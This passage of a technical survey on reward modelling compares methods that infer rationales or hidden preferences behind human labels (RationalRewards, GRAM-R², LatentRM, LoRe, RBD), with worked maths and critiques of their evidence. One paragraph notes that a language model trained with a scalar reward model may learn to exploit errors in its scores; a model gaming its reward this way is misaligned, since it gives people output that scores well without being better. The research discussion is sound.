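| Teacher (32B) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Student after plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 66.2 | 78.9 |

RationalRewards has a quarter of its teacher's parameters and matched or beat it on every benchmark. The two are level on MMRB2 generation, and EditReward-Bench has only 133 comparisons, so a 2-point gap there could easily be chance.

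The main ablation, in the plain-distillation row, uses the same teacher, student and amount of data but leaves out preference-anchored rationalization. The resulting student scored 4.7 to 17.3 points below RationalRewards, and on one benchmark it did worse than before training. This rules out the explanation that a small model improves just by imitating a larger one.

The ablation does not show that the rationales caused the gain, because removing the anchoring also removes the human labels. RationalRewards outperformed its teacher on most benchmarks, which suggests that it learned something from the labels that the teacher hadn't learned. A model trained on the same 80,000 labels with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss might have learned just as much. The ablation also does not separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the check. Separating them would require a run in which the teacher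 explains each pair without a hint and the developer keeps only the rationales that agree with the label.

A comparison with EditReward's reward model comes closest to testing the rationales. That model has 7 billion parameters, outputs only a score and was trained on 200,000 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter version of RationalRewards, which used 30,000 editing pairs, scored 68.5% on MMRB2 editing, against 67.2% for EditReward's model, and 75.7% on GenAI-Bench editing, against 65.7%. This is decent evidence that written reasoning reduces the number of labels needed. However, the rationales also carry knowledge from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to that knowledge.

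Reinforcement learning with RationalRewards as the reward model raised the image generator FLUX.1-dev's score from 61.0 to 70.3 on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images follow their prompts. Using the untrained 32B teacher as the judge instead raised the score to only 66.5.

### Self-training with a preference-proving model

PARROT relies on a general-purpose model to explain labels. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to do this, using examples of human reasoning. Their preference-proving model has 14 billion parameters and learned from about 40,500 preference pairs in the HelpSteer3 dataset, for which people had written feedback and comparisons. Given a pair and its label, it writes a "proof" that the label is right. They argue that training the prover takes far less annotated data than training a reward model, because the prover only has to explain preferences,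 not predict them.

The prover then wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs that had none. It produced four candidates for each pair, and the one with the highest score became the rationale:

score = −log π(z|x,y) / log π(z).

Here π(z|x,y) is the probability that the prover generates the explanation given the pair and its label, and π(z) is the probability that it generates the same text with no context. Both logarithms are negative, as is the score, and values nearer zero are better. Suppose a detailed explanation has a log-probability of −40 in context and −80 without it, which gives a score of −0.5. A stock remark such as "A is clearer and more helpful" might have log-probabilities of −9 and −10, which give −0.9, so the detailed explanation scores better.

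An extended version of the paper, *GRAM-R²* (2025), presents this as choosing the explanation with the highest posterior probability, but the derivation doesn't work because it starts by multiplying by the explanation's prior probability and ends by dividing by it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio π(z|x,y)/π(z) is proportional to the probability of the pair and label given the explanation. The ratio therefore measures how specific the explanation is to the case, without accounting for its prior plausibility. The score still makes sense as a way to avoid boilerplate, but it rewards any detail tied to the pair, so an explanation that quotes both responses at length could score well whichever label it supports.

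The reward model trains on these explanations and then on unlabelled pairs. In each of three rounds, it predicts labels for 750,000 pairs, the prover explains the 500,000 most confident predictions, and the reward model trains again on the enlarged dataset. In EM terms, both the label and the rationale are hidden for these pairs, and the method fills in the label by hard assignment. Finally, the reward model trains on the human-written explanations in HelpSteer3.

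| Model with 8 billion parameters | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, same million labels | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Generative reward model without rationales, same million labels | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7% | 81.0% |

A 3-billion-parameter version gained by similar amounts. These improvements are large, but the comparison holds only the million labels fixed. GRAM-R² also used the human-written explanations, a 14-billion-parameter model to generate more explanations, and 1.5 million extra pairs. The results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the inferred reasoning contributed.

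### Whether a model can justify any label

The main objection to this approach is that a model shown the label may produce a spurious justification for it, whether or not the label is right. Lee, Bai and colleagues warn of this, so their LatentRM never shows the label to the model that writes the reasoning.

PARROT's consistency check is meant to filter out bad justifications. Wang, Wei and colleagues list three common kinds of rejected rationale: vague praise that fits both images, descriptions of things that aren't in the images, and rationales that favour the other image despite the hint. The check should work well against vagueness. It is much weaker against invented details, because its published prompt contains the user's request and the rationale but neither image, so an invented detail fails only if it points to the wrong image. Suppose the teacher justifies a preference for A by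 praising a sunset that A doesn't contain. The rationale still favours A, so it passes.

The check is also easy to pass because the rationale includes the summary and each aspect's scores and winner, so the teacher can often read off the verdict without considering the arguments. A stricter check would remove the scores and verdicts and supply the images. Even that would show only that the rationale is a good argument for the label. Showing that it was also the judge's argument would require evidence from the judges themselves.

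Some labels are mistakes. Suppose 1,000 judges compare two responses, 900 with reasons to prefer B and 100 with reasons to prefer A, and 5% of each group click the wrong button. Then 95 judges choose A deliberately and 45 choose it by accident, so 32% of the A labels are mistakes. Given an A label, the true posterior therefore puts a probability of 0.32 on reasoning that favours B. The consistency check rejects all such reasoning, so every A label that survives is paired with an argument for A, even if the judge chose A by accident. When the difference between the responses is subtle, the teacher sometimes writes a rationale for B despite the hint, and the check then discards a rationale that may have been correct.

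Discarding the pair does remove a bad label from the training data, so the check could still help if wrong labels fail it more often than right ones. We can't tell whether they do from the overall survival rate of 72%. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. If 80% of rationales for right labels pass and 40% of those for wrong labels pass, the overall rate is 72% and the share of wrong labels falls to 11%. If both kinds pass 72% of the time, the overall rate is the same but the share stays at 20%. A developer could find out by flipping some labels and comparing the survival rates of flipped and unflipped pairs.

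Rejection sampling gives more protection against wrong labels. Suppose a model that doesn't see the label picks the better response 75% of the time. With one attempt per pair, it matches 75% of the right labels and 25% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the matches cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 8%. (With five independent attempts, it would match 76% of the wrong labels at least once, and most of the benefit would disappear.) But one attempt also loses a quarter of the right labels, and these are the cases where people have information that the model lacks. A model that sees the label can learn from those cases, but it can't distinguish them from mistakes. I think the choice between the two approaches depends on whether the developer has more confidence in the labels or in the model.

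Distillation also offers some protection against random label errors. The student never sees the label, so it learns to write the rationales that are common for pairs of a given kind. If most similar pairs favour B, a few accidental A labels will have little effect, as long as the student doesn't memorise them. But distillation can pass on consistent errors. If judges tend to pick longer answers without realising it, a teacher that has to explain those picks will probably write that the longer answer is more thorough. The student then learns both the bias and a plausible reason for it, which makes the bias harder to spot than it would be in a bare score.

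In principle, the KL term in the ELBO discourages far-fetched explanations. But PARROT reduces this term only by moving the student towards the teacher, so nothing pushes the teacher's rationales towards what someone could have written before knowing the answer.

Wrong labels are a greater risk in GRAM-R², because the reward model supplies many of the labels itself. If it mislabels a pair, the prover writes a proof for the wrong label, and the reward model is then trained on both in the next round. To limit the spread of such errors, Wang, Mu and colleagues take a majority vote over several predictions, discard labels below a confidence threshold, and remove rationales that are too long, badly formatted or missing the predicted label. These measures address unstable or uncertain predictions, but a wrong label can still pass every check if the model predicts it consistently and with high confidence,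 since its proof can be well formed.

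## Training the reasoning and the score together

Distillation copies the explanations that survive filtering, whether or not they help a reward model score new responses. In LatentRM, Lee and colleagues instead have one model write the reasoning and reward it when that reasoning leads a second model to the right scores. LatentRM builds on earlier models that write a critique of a response before scoring it.

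### Earlier models that critique before scoring

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, added a critique from another language model to the text that a scalar reward model reads. The effect depended on which model wrote the critiques. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a reward model built on LLaMA-7B had an accuracy of 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and 43.1% with critiques from the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The method also requires running the separate critic model every time the reward model scores a response.

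*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024) removed that need by teaching the reward model to write its own critiques. The model, CLoud, is one network that outputs both text and a score. It first learns to imitate critiques from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critique of every response in the training set, and these replace Llama's. Finally, it trains on the Bradley–Terry loss, with scores that depend on the critiques, plus a second loss that preserves its ability to write them. On RewardBench, CLoud beat ordinary reward models by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion.

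Rewriting the critiques was essential, because a scorer needs to be trained on the kind of critique it will be given in use. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scores on the larger model's critiques instead, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller reward model and 3.03 for the larger one. This left the smaller one slightly worse than a reward model that wrote no critiques.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Critic-RM, which trains a model on its own critiques instead of a larger model's. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model writes ten critiques of each response, with a score from 1 to 10 in each critique. Critic-RM keeps a preference pair only if the chosen response has the higher average score. The model then either summarises the critiques or picks the best two. Training begins with critique writing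 alone and gradually shifts to scoring. On RewardBench, Critic-RM reached 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with selected critiques. With the same starting model and preference pairs, CLoud reached 87.6% and an ordinary reward model 86.4%.

Lee and colleagues describe LatentRM as the first model of this kind to treat reasoning as a latent variable. That claim needs some qualification, because Yu and colleagues had already called critiques latent variables and derived a lower bound from Jensen's inequality. However, they don't train on the bound itself, which contains a KL divergence from the critique writer to an ideal distribution of critiques that nobody can compute. They use the filtered critiques in place of the ideal ones and reverse the direction of the divergence, which turns this part of the loss into ordinary imitation. LatentRM makes what the writer learns depend on whether it helps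 the scorer, which Yu and colleagues' training does not do.

### LatentRM's objective and its two gradients

LatentRM consists of two networks that start as copies of the same language model. The generator reads the prompt and its candidate responses (x) and writes reasoning (z). It is instructed to list criteria in order of priority, evaluate each response against them and then give each response a written score from 0 to 10. The scorer reads x and z. In place of each written score, it outputs a number computed from its internal state just before that score appears. By then it has read the whole evaluation and the written scores of any earlier responses.

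The training data can rank more than two responses, so the Plackett–Luce model gives the label's probability. With two responses, this model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Write θ for the generator's parameters and ω for the scorer's, so that the prior is p_θ(z|x) and the probability of the label given the reasoning is p_ω(y|x,z). Lee and colleagues maximise the ELBO. They could have trained another model to sample from the posterior, as *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) does for reasoning that leads to known answers, but they set q equal to the prior instead. The KL term, which charges for departing from the prior, is then zero, and the objective becomes

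L = Σ_z p_θ(z|x) log p_ω(y|x,z).

In words, the generator writes reasoning without seeing the label, and L measures how well the scorer then predicts the label on average.

The scorer's parameters appear only inside the logarithm, so their gradient is

∇_ω L = Σ_z p_θ(z|x) ∇_ω log p_ω(y|x,z).

For a pair with score gap d in favour of the chosen response, ∇_ω log p_ω(y|x,z) equals (1 − σ(d)) ∇_ω d. This is the same gradient as in ordinary reward-model training, with the reasoning as extra input.

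The generator's parameters appear only in the probabilities of the traces (a trace is one sampled piece of reasoning). Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

∇_θ L = Σ_z p_θ(z|x) log p_ω(y|x,z) ∇_θ log p_θ(z|x).

This has the form of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning update, where the reward for writing z is the log-likelihood of the label. Both gradients are averages over the generator's output, so we can estimate them by sampling.

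### One training step, with numbers

Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The generator writes eight traces for each of the 128 prompts in a batch.
2. The scorer reads each trace and computes the log-likelihood of the recorded label, which becomes the trace's reward.
3. Subtracting the average reward for the same prompt from each reward gives the trace's advantage.
4. The scorer takes a gradient step to make the labels more probable, and the generator takes one to make traces with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

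The subtraction in step 3 reduces noise. A log-likelihood is never positive, so without a baseline every sampled trace would become less probable, and only the differences in the size of the decrease would be informative. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the average log-likelihood of the other traces as the baseline. With eight traces, this makes every advantage 8/7 as large as it would be with an average over all eight, so the direction of the update is the same.

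Lee and colleagues add one rule that doesn't come from the bound. A trace that breaks the required format gets an advantage 1 below the lowest advantage among the valid traces, or −1 if no trace is valid.

Suppose the generator can write only four traces for one pair, each with probability 0.25. The first points out a factual error in the rejected response, the second points out a minor flaw, the third praises both responses equally, and the fourth mistakes the rejected response's confident tone for accuracy.

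| Score gap for the chosen response | Probability of the label | Log-likelihood | Advantage | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 | +0.525 | 0.388 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | −0.474 | +0.178 | 0.274 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | −0.041 | 0.220 |
| −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 | −0.661 | 0.118 |

The bound is the average log-likelihood, −0.652. The true log marginal likelihood is the logarithm of the average probability, log 0.568 = −0.566, so the bound is 0.086 lower.

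The last column matters because, as Phan and colleagues show in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), each trace's ∇_θ log p_θ(z|x) is weighted by its posterior probability in the exact gradient of the log marginal likelihood. Subtracting the prior probability of 0.25 from each weight allows a comparison with LatentRM's update, and doesn't change the gradient because the probabilities always sum to 1. The resulting weights are +0.138, +0.024, −0.030 and −0.132. LatentRM's advantages, multiplied by the same prior probability, are +0.131, +0.044, −0.010 and −0.165.

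The two updates are similar here, but they differ more when a trace is badly misleading. If the last gap were −5 instead of −1, its figure in the exact gradient would be −0.247, close to the limit of −0.25. In LatentRM's update, which has no such limit, it would be −0.858. The trace that praises both responses equally would then have an advantage of +0.882, because it is less misleading than the worst one. LatentRM therefore puts more emphasis on avoiding bad reasoning than the exact gradient does. That could be useful in a reward model that writes one trace and relies on it.

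### What the gap means for hidden reasons

The shortfall of 0.086 is the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior. Tang and colleagues, who use the same bound to train models on mathematics, note that it is tight if every trace gives the label the same probability. The label then provides no evidence about which trace came before it. Maximising the bound therefore favours models whose traces all lead to the same prediction.

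This is a problem for anyone who wants to recover a criterion that varies between judgements. The judge who attends to correctness with probability 0.7 and to style otherwise picks A 69% of the time overall. A model that predicts A with probability 0.69 whichever criterion the reasoning mentions has the same average log-likelihood as the true explanation, −0.619 per label. But the bound is −0.904 for the true explanation and −0.619 for the other model, so training on the bound would move away from the true explanation.

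A more basic reason to doubt that z represents the judge's reasons is that the generator isn't given the label, so its reasoning contains no information about the label that the prompt and responses lack. A scorer with unlimited computing power could also predict just as well without the reasoning. The reasoning can still help a real scorer because an ordinary reward model has to do all its reasoning in a single pass through the network, as Ankner and colleagues point out. In LatentRM, z is therefore closer to intermediate steps in computing the score than to a record of why someone chose A.

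A tighter bound would reduce the pressure towards uniform predictions. Tang and colleagues tighten it by averaging the label's probability over n traces before taking the logarithm. In the four-trace example, n = 2 raises the bound from −0.652 to −0.607, which closes about half the gap to the true value, and larger n closes more of it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this version did better than the single-trace bound when both used four traces per update. Its test accuracy was similar to that of reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker. The gradient gets noisier as n grows. LatentRM already samples eight traces per prompt, so trying the tighter bound would take little extra computation.

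*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) samples reasoning both with and without showing the model the answer. With preference data, showing the model the label would bring back some of the risk of spurious justification.

### Accuracy on preference data

Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They began with 80,000 examples covering general conversation, mathematics, science, coding and safety, along with adversarial comparisons designed to expose bias. They discarded the 40% that small networks could predict most easily from surface features of the text, which left 43,201 examples for training and 4,799 for testing. About a third of the training examples come from UltraFeedback, which was labelled by an AI judge, so those examples have no human reasoning to recover.

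Three other models were trained on the same data. ScalarRM scores each response without writing anything. GenerativeRM only writes scores, and reinforcement learning rewards it for ranking the responses correctly. MultitaskRM has the same two networks as LatentRM and trains its scorer the same way, but its generator is rewarded according to how well the scores it writes agree with the recorded ranking. Agreement is measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

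| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Held-out τ | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScalarRM | −0.781 | 0.718 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| GenerativeRM | – | 0.611 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| MultitaskRM | −0.698 | 0.756 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | −0.692 | 0.759 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The held-out figures are averages over the five kinds of data. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle errors when the style favours the worse answer, and PPE Correctness uses hard problems in areas such as mathematics, science and coding.

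Written reasoning clearly helped. ScalarRM's accuracy on RM-Bench dropped from 86.7% on the easy pairs to 61.6% on the hard ones, where style is most misleading, whereas LatentRM's dropped only from 83.5% to 81.3%. But ScalarRM processes one response at a time and LatentRM processes them side by side, so some of LatentRM's advantage may come from direct comparison.

Only the comparison with MultitaskRM tests joint training, since the two methods differ mainly in the generator's reward. LatentRM scored just 1.1 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.2 higher on PPE Correctness. It was ahead in all four subject areas of RM-Bench and four of the five parts of PPE Correctness, which is mildly encouraging. But each result comes from a single run, and sampling error on RM-Bench's 4,000 or so pairs is about 0.6 points for each model, so a second run with a different seed could plausibly reverse the order.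 The baselines also trained with a small penalty for departing from the starting model, which Lee and colleagues do not list for LatentRM.

LatentRM did worse on safety. On the held-out safety pairs its τ was 0.850, compared with 0.875 for MultitaskRM and 0.929 for ScalarRM. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to accuracies of 92.5%, 93.8% and 96.5%, so LatentRM made about twice as many mistakes as the model that wrote no reasoning. (On the safety part of RM-Bench, it was slightly ahead of both.)

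Lee and colleagues suggest that LatentRM concentrated on general conversation and mathematics, which make up 70% of the training data. But the baselines trained on the same mixture, so something about LatentRM must make the imbalance matter more. One possibility is the scale of its rewards, which are log-likelihoods. These can vary widely for a long list of responses, but hardly at all for a pair the scorer already ranks confidently. For example, two traces that lead to score gaps of 3 and 5 have rewards of −0.049 and −0.007, so pairs like these have little influence on the generator.

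LatentRM also did poorly on instruction following. It scored 55.4% on that part of PPE Correctness, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while ScalarRM scored 64.1%. All the models that wrote reasoning did poorly on this part.

Other groups' results provide context for LatentRM's absolute scores, although the training data and starting models differ. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes a 4-billion-parameter scalar model trained on 26 million curated pairs, about 600 times as many as LatentRM. It scored 81.6% on RM-Bench, slightly below LatentRM, and 74.7% on PPE Correctness, slightly above LatentRM. This suggests that reasoning can compensate for having much less training data, though the starting model also contributed, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct already scored 77.8% on RM-Bench by writing out its judgements before any reward training. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the same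 Skywork series scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 83.4% on PPE Correctness, both far above LatentRM's scores.

LatentRM also scores lower than another 4-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained that model on 20,000 examples, first to pick a response immediately and then to reason before picking. It scored 84.6% when it always reasoned. When it reasoned only in cases where its immediate pick was uncertain, it scored 84.5% and used 20% fewer tokens. LatentRM writes a full evaluation every time.

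### Using the reward models to train a language model

Lee and colleagues then used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A larger model, Qwen3.7-plus, compared the trained models' answers to 200 prompts from each of the five data sources. The win rates below correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Opponent of the model trained with LatentRM | LatentRM's win rate |
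|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 56.9% |
| Model trained with ScalarRM | 58.5% |
| Model trained with GenerativeRM | 51.5% |
| Model trained with MultitaskRM | 52.0% |

With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 points. The model trained with LatentRM did clearly better than the starting model and the one trained with ScalarRM, but its results against the other two trained models are consistent with a tie. It did worse than the model trained with MultitaskRM on safety and adversarial prompts. It wrote the shortest answers of the four trained models, averaging 1,289 tokens, so it did not increase its reward by padding them.

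LatentRM's win rate was 1.6 points higher against the model trained with ScalarRM than against the starting model. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that training with ScalarRM made the language model worse, because the model learned to exploit errors in the scores. This is a well-known problem, but such a small difference is weak evidence for it here.

### When the written scores are wrong

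Lee and colleagues found that when the generator's written scores favoured the wrong response, LatentRM's scorer often still ranked the responses correctly, and did so much more often than MultitaskRM's. For example, an evaluation might point out an arithmetic mistake in one response but still give it 7.5 and the correct response 7.0. A scorer that reads the evaluation can base its ranking on the mistake and disregard the written scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that LatentRM uses the reasoning, and suggest that its generator writes more informative evaluations because it isn't trained to get the written scores right.

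The scorer could also recover by ignoring the reasoning and judging the responses directly, which LatentRM's objective encourages to some extent. In the four-trace example, each trace's push on the scorer is its weight multiplied by 1 − σ(d). With LatentRM's equal weights, the pushes are 0.030, 0.094, 0.125 and 0.183, and the most misleading trace has the largest. Much of the scorer's training therefore consists of learning to reach the right answer despite bad reasoning. With posterior weights, the most misleading trace's push would be only 0.087.

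MultitaskRM's scorer also trains with equal weights, so the weighting alone can't explain why LatentRM recovers more often. The difference may arise because the two models' generators get different comparisons wrong. MultitaskRM's generator trains to write correct scores, so its remaining errors are probably on the hardest comparisons, where any scorer would be less accurate. LatentRM's generator has no such training, and its wrong scores may include many on easy comparisons. A fair test would compare the two scorers on the same responses. Swapping in reasoning from an unrelated prompt would then show whether LatentRM's scorer depends on the content of the reasoning, but Lee and colleagues did not run that experiment.

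## Learning hidden features and weights by alternating updates

A short list of features and weights contains much less to infer than LatentRM's written reasoning. A judge's weights, like a judge's type, apply to all of that judge's labels, so estimating them requires a dataset that records who gave each label.

### Two regressions in one model

The model is the factorised score from earlier, in which a judge's reward for response y to prompt x is

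r(x,y) = w·R(x,y).

Here R(x,y) is a list of K unnamed features that all judges share, and w is the judge's own list of K weights. Training has to find both from the labels.

The simplest version starts from an embedding e(x,y), a long list of numbers that a language model computes for the response. The features are R(x,y) = Vᵀe(x,y), where V is a matrix to learn. For a preference pair, let Δ be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The score gap is then

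d = w·(VᵀΔ) = Σ_i Σ_k Δ_i V_ik w_k.

If V is fixed, VᵀΔ is a list of K known numbers and the gap is linear in w, so an ordinary logistic regression on each judge's labels gives that judge's weights. If the weights are fixed, the gap is linear in the entries of V, so one large logistic regression on all judges' labels gives V, with the products Δ_i w_k as features. The loss is biconvex in V and w, like the loss of the two-weight network described earlier.

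The two regressions differ greatly in size. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and eight features, one regression fits 8 weights for each judge, while the other fits the 32,768 entries of V.

### The alternating procedure

A developer can fit the model as follows:

1. Compute the embedding of every response once, and store the difference Δ for each pair.
2. Choose the number of features and a starting value for V.
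3. Hold V fixed and fit each judge's weights to that judge's labels.
4. Hold the weights fixed and fit V to all the labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss on a separate validation set stops improving.
6. For a new judge, keep V and carry out only step 3.

A full fit in step 3 or 4 never raises the training loss, although the procedure may converge to a saddle point. A few gradient steps can replace each full fit. Step 6 makes the approach well suited to personalisation because a new judge adds only K unknowns. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes a method of this kind that needs only about 10 responses from a new user.

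Suppose two judges each see equal numbers of two kinds of response pair. In one kind, the responses differ by one unit of accuracy, and in the other by one unit of politeness. Judge 1 picks the more accurate response 88.1% of the time and the politer one 73.1% of the time, which correspond to score gaps of 2 and 1. Judge 2's rates are 73.1% and 62.2%, for gaps of 1 and 0.5. One feature is enough to account for both judges' choices because Judge 1's gaps are exactly twice Judge 2's.

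The updates start from V = (1, 1), so the feature is accuracy plus politeness. For each judge, the model then predicts the same rate for both kinds of pair, and the best weight makes that rate equal the average of the judge's two observed rates. The resulting weights are 1.42 and 0.74. With those weights fixed, the best V is (1.39, 0.70), so accuracy already counts about twice as much as politeness.

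| Score gap | Judge 1, accuracy | Judge 1, politeness | Judge 2, accuracy | Judge 2, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fitting the weights | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| After fitting V | 1.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| After fitting the weights again | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The example is easy because it uses exact choice rates and has only four unknowns. With real labels, the developer's choices matter much more.

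The model needs enough hidden features to represent how judges differ, but not so many that it can memorise the training labels. Practitioners usually choose the number by comparing several values on validation data.

**Signed or non-negative weights.** Non-negative weights that sum to 1 are easy to read as shares of a judge's concern. But they can't represent dislike, so if one judge likes long answers and another hates them, the model needs one feature for length and another for brevity. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared the two kinds of weights on simulated judges with opposing tastes. With a single feature, accuracy was 50.9% for non-negative weights, about the same as guessing, and 89.0% for signed weights. With two features, non-negative weights reached 88.8%.

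A regularisation penalty can keep the learned rewards small or close to those of an existing reward model. Given the size of V, this choice may matter more than the others.

The backbone, the language model that computes the embeddings, can be frozen or trained. If it is frozen, both regressions are convex and take little compute. One of Eldagla and colleagues' fits, with eight features and 200 judges, took about three minutes without a GPU. Training the backbone lets the features adapt to the data, but step 4 then becomes neural-network training and is no longer convex.

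In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the backbone's weights separately for each judge, but restrict each change to a product of two thin matrices, one shared by all judges and one specific to the judge. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their method correctly predicted 74.65% of choices in five prolific workers' comparisons of summaries, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. They also prove that sharing a matrix reduces the number of labels needed, but the proof assumes that training finds the parameters with the highest likelihood.

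### LoRe and the fault in its data

LoRe (2025), short for Low-Rank Reward Modeling, is the best-known use of alternating updates for this purpose. It takes embeddings from a frozen reward model and requires each judge's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Its developers tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses, and reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a single Bradley–Terry model. Accuracy was just as high for new judges, whose weights were estimated from an average of fewer than four labelled examples each.

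Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and they describe two faults in the released code. The first affects the pretrained reward direction, which LoRe can use as an anchor for its features. The code loaded the model without its scoring layer and took the direction from a column of an unrelated internal layer.

The second fault is more serious. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could use the brackets to identify the rejected response. The test pairs had the same flaw, so held-out accuracy did not reveal it. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

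They say, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the preprocessing fault caused the discrepancy. A public statement from the developers would be better evidence, especially since the explanation is incomplete. With the fault, accuracy in Eldagla and colleagues' tests was about 98%, not 71%, and they do not explain the difference.

Other results also make 71% look too high. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, ran LoRe on PRISM with a different backbone and got 60.0%, compared with 60.1% for a single Bradley–Terry model. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model with no personalisation reached 64.0% on PRISM judges it had not seen. The data splits and models differ, so neither result is a direct replication. Still, LoRe's published gain on PRISM is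 not good evidence that the method recovers individual preferences.

### Separating shared preferences from individual ones

Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), makes it possible to check whether the individual weights do anything. It writes each judge's weights as

w = w̄ + δ,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ is the judge's own departure from it. Setting every δ to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population. The drop in accuracy shows how much the individual terms contribute at test time. The weights can be negative, and separate penalties limit the size of the shared reward and of the departures. RBD updates all the unknowns together instead of alternating, but it fits the same kind of product.

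Because of the change-of-basis ambiguity, Eldagla and colleagues report only the combined directions Vw̄ and V(w̄ + δ) and do not interpret single features. The combined directions determine the rewards and do not depend on how they split into features and weights.

One experiment compared RBD with the corrected LoRe on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, using 200 English-language judges with a median of 225 pairs each. With more than one feature, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training labels but predicted only 61% of the test labels. RBD fitted 72.5% and predicted 67%. The pretrained reward model, with no further training, predicted 64%.

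LoRe clearly memorised its training data. With eight features, V has more entries than there were training pairs (roughly 27,000). The comparison is slightly unfair to LoRe, though, because Eldagla and colleagues switched off its penalty for departing from the pretrained reward direction. They describe this as the setting most favourable to LoRe, but LoRe scored below the pretrained model, so the penalty would probably have helped.

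On Community Alignment, the per-judge terms contributed −0.0007 ± 0.0019 to RBD's test accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. All of RBD's 3-point gain over the pretrained model came from the shared direction. Removing the penalty on the per-judge terms didn't change this, and neither did looking only at judges with at least 200 or 250 pairs.

Estimating δ did not improve predictions for new judges either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the features and shared weights to 140 judges, then estimated δ for each of the other 60. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of the new judges' choices. Accuracy was 65.4% when they added a δ estimated from five labels, and 66.1% when they used 50 labels.

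### What the planted signals establish

A null result could mean that judges have no stable differences, or that the method can't find them. To tell these apart, Eldagla and colleagues planted known differences in two datasets.

The first was synthetic. They built 60 simulated judges, each with likes and dislikes across ten concepts, and had them compare responses from a common pool of 1,200. The judges disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs.

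The second experiment used real response pairs from PRISM, with about 15 pairs per judge. The researchers picked a direction in the embedding space, removed the existing preference along it and added an artificial one. In this setup, the judges form two groups with opposite preferences, so no single reward can suit both. RBD's test accuracy was 0.83 with the artificial preference and 0.54 without it.

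The next table compares two ways of scoring a judge's test pairs, using either one direction fitted to everyone or a direction fitted to that judge.

| Data | One direction for everyone | Judge's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic judges | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| PRISM, artificial preference added | 57.3% | 87.7% |
| PRISM, nothing added | 57.3% | 54.2% |

The method can therefore find individual preferences from as few as 15 labels per judge when those preferences are strong and simple, but this does not show that it would have found the judges' real preferences. The weakest preference added to PRISM was half as long as a typical embedding difference. If a difference is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction is only about 1/64 of its length, so the weakest added preference was about 32 times as large as that component. The simulation also dropped every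 pair on which a judge was close to indifferent, which made the synthetic judges' choices unusually clear-cut. Even so, RBD matched only about half of the judges to their own planted direction in the identification test.

Several kinds of real difference could have escaped RBD:

- Individual preferences may be weak compared with the noise in people's choices.
- The frozen backbone comes from a general-purpose reward model, whose embeddings may carry little information about the qualities on which people disagree.
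- A judge may care about different things for different prompts, whereas RBD gives each judge one fixed set of weights.
- Using only English conversations from Community Alignment may have removed some of the disagreement between countries.

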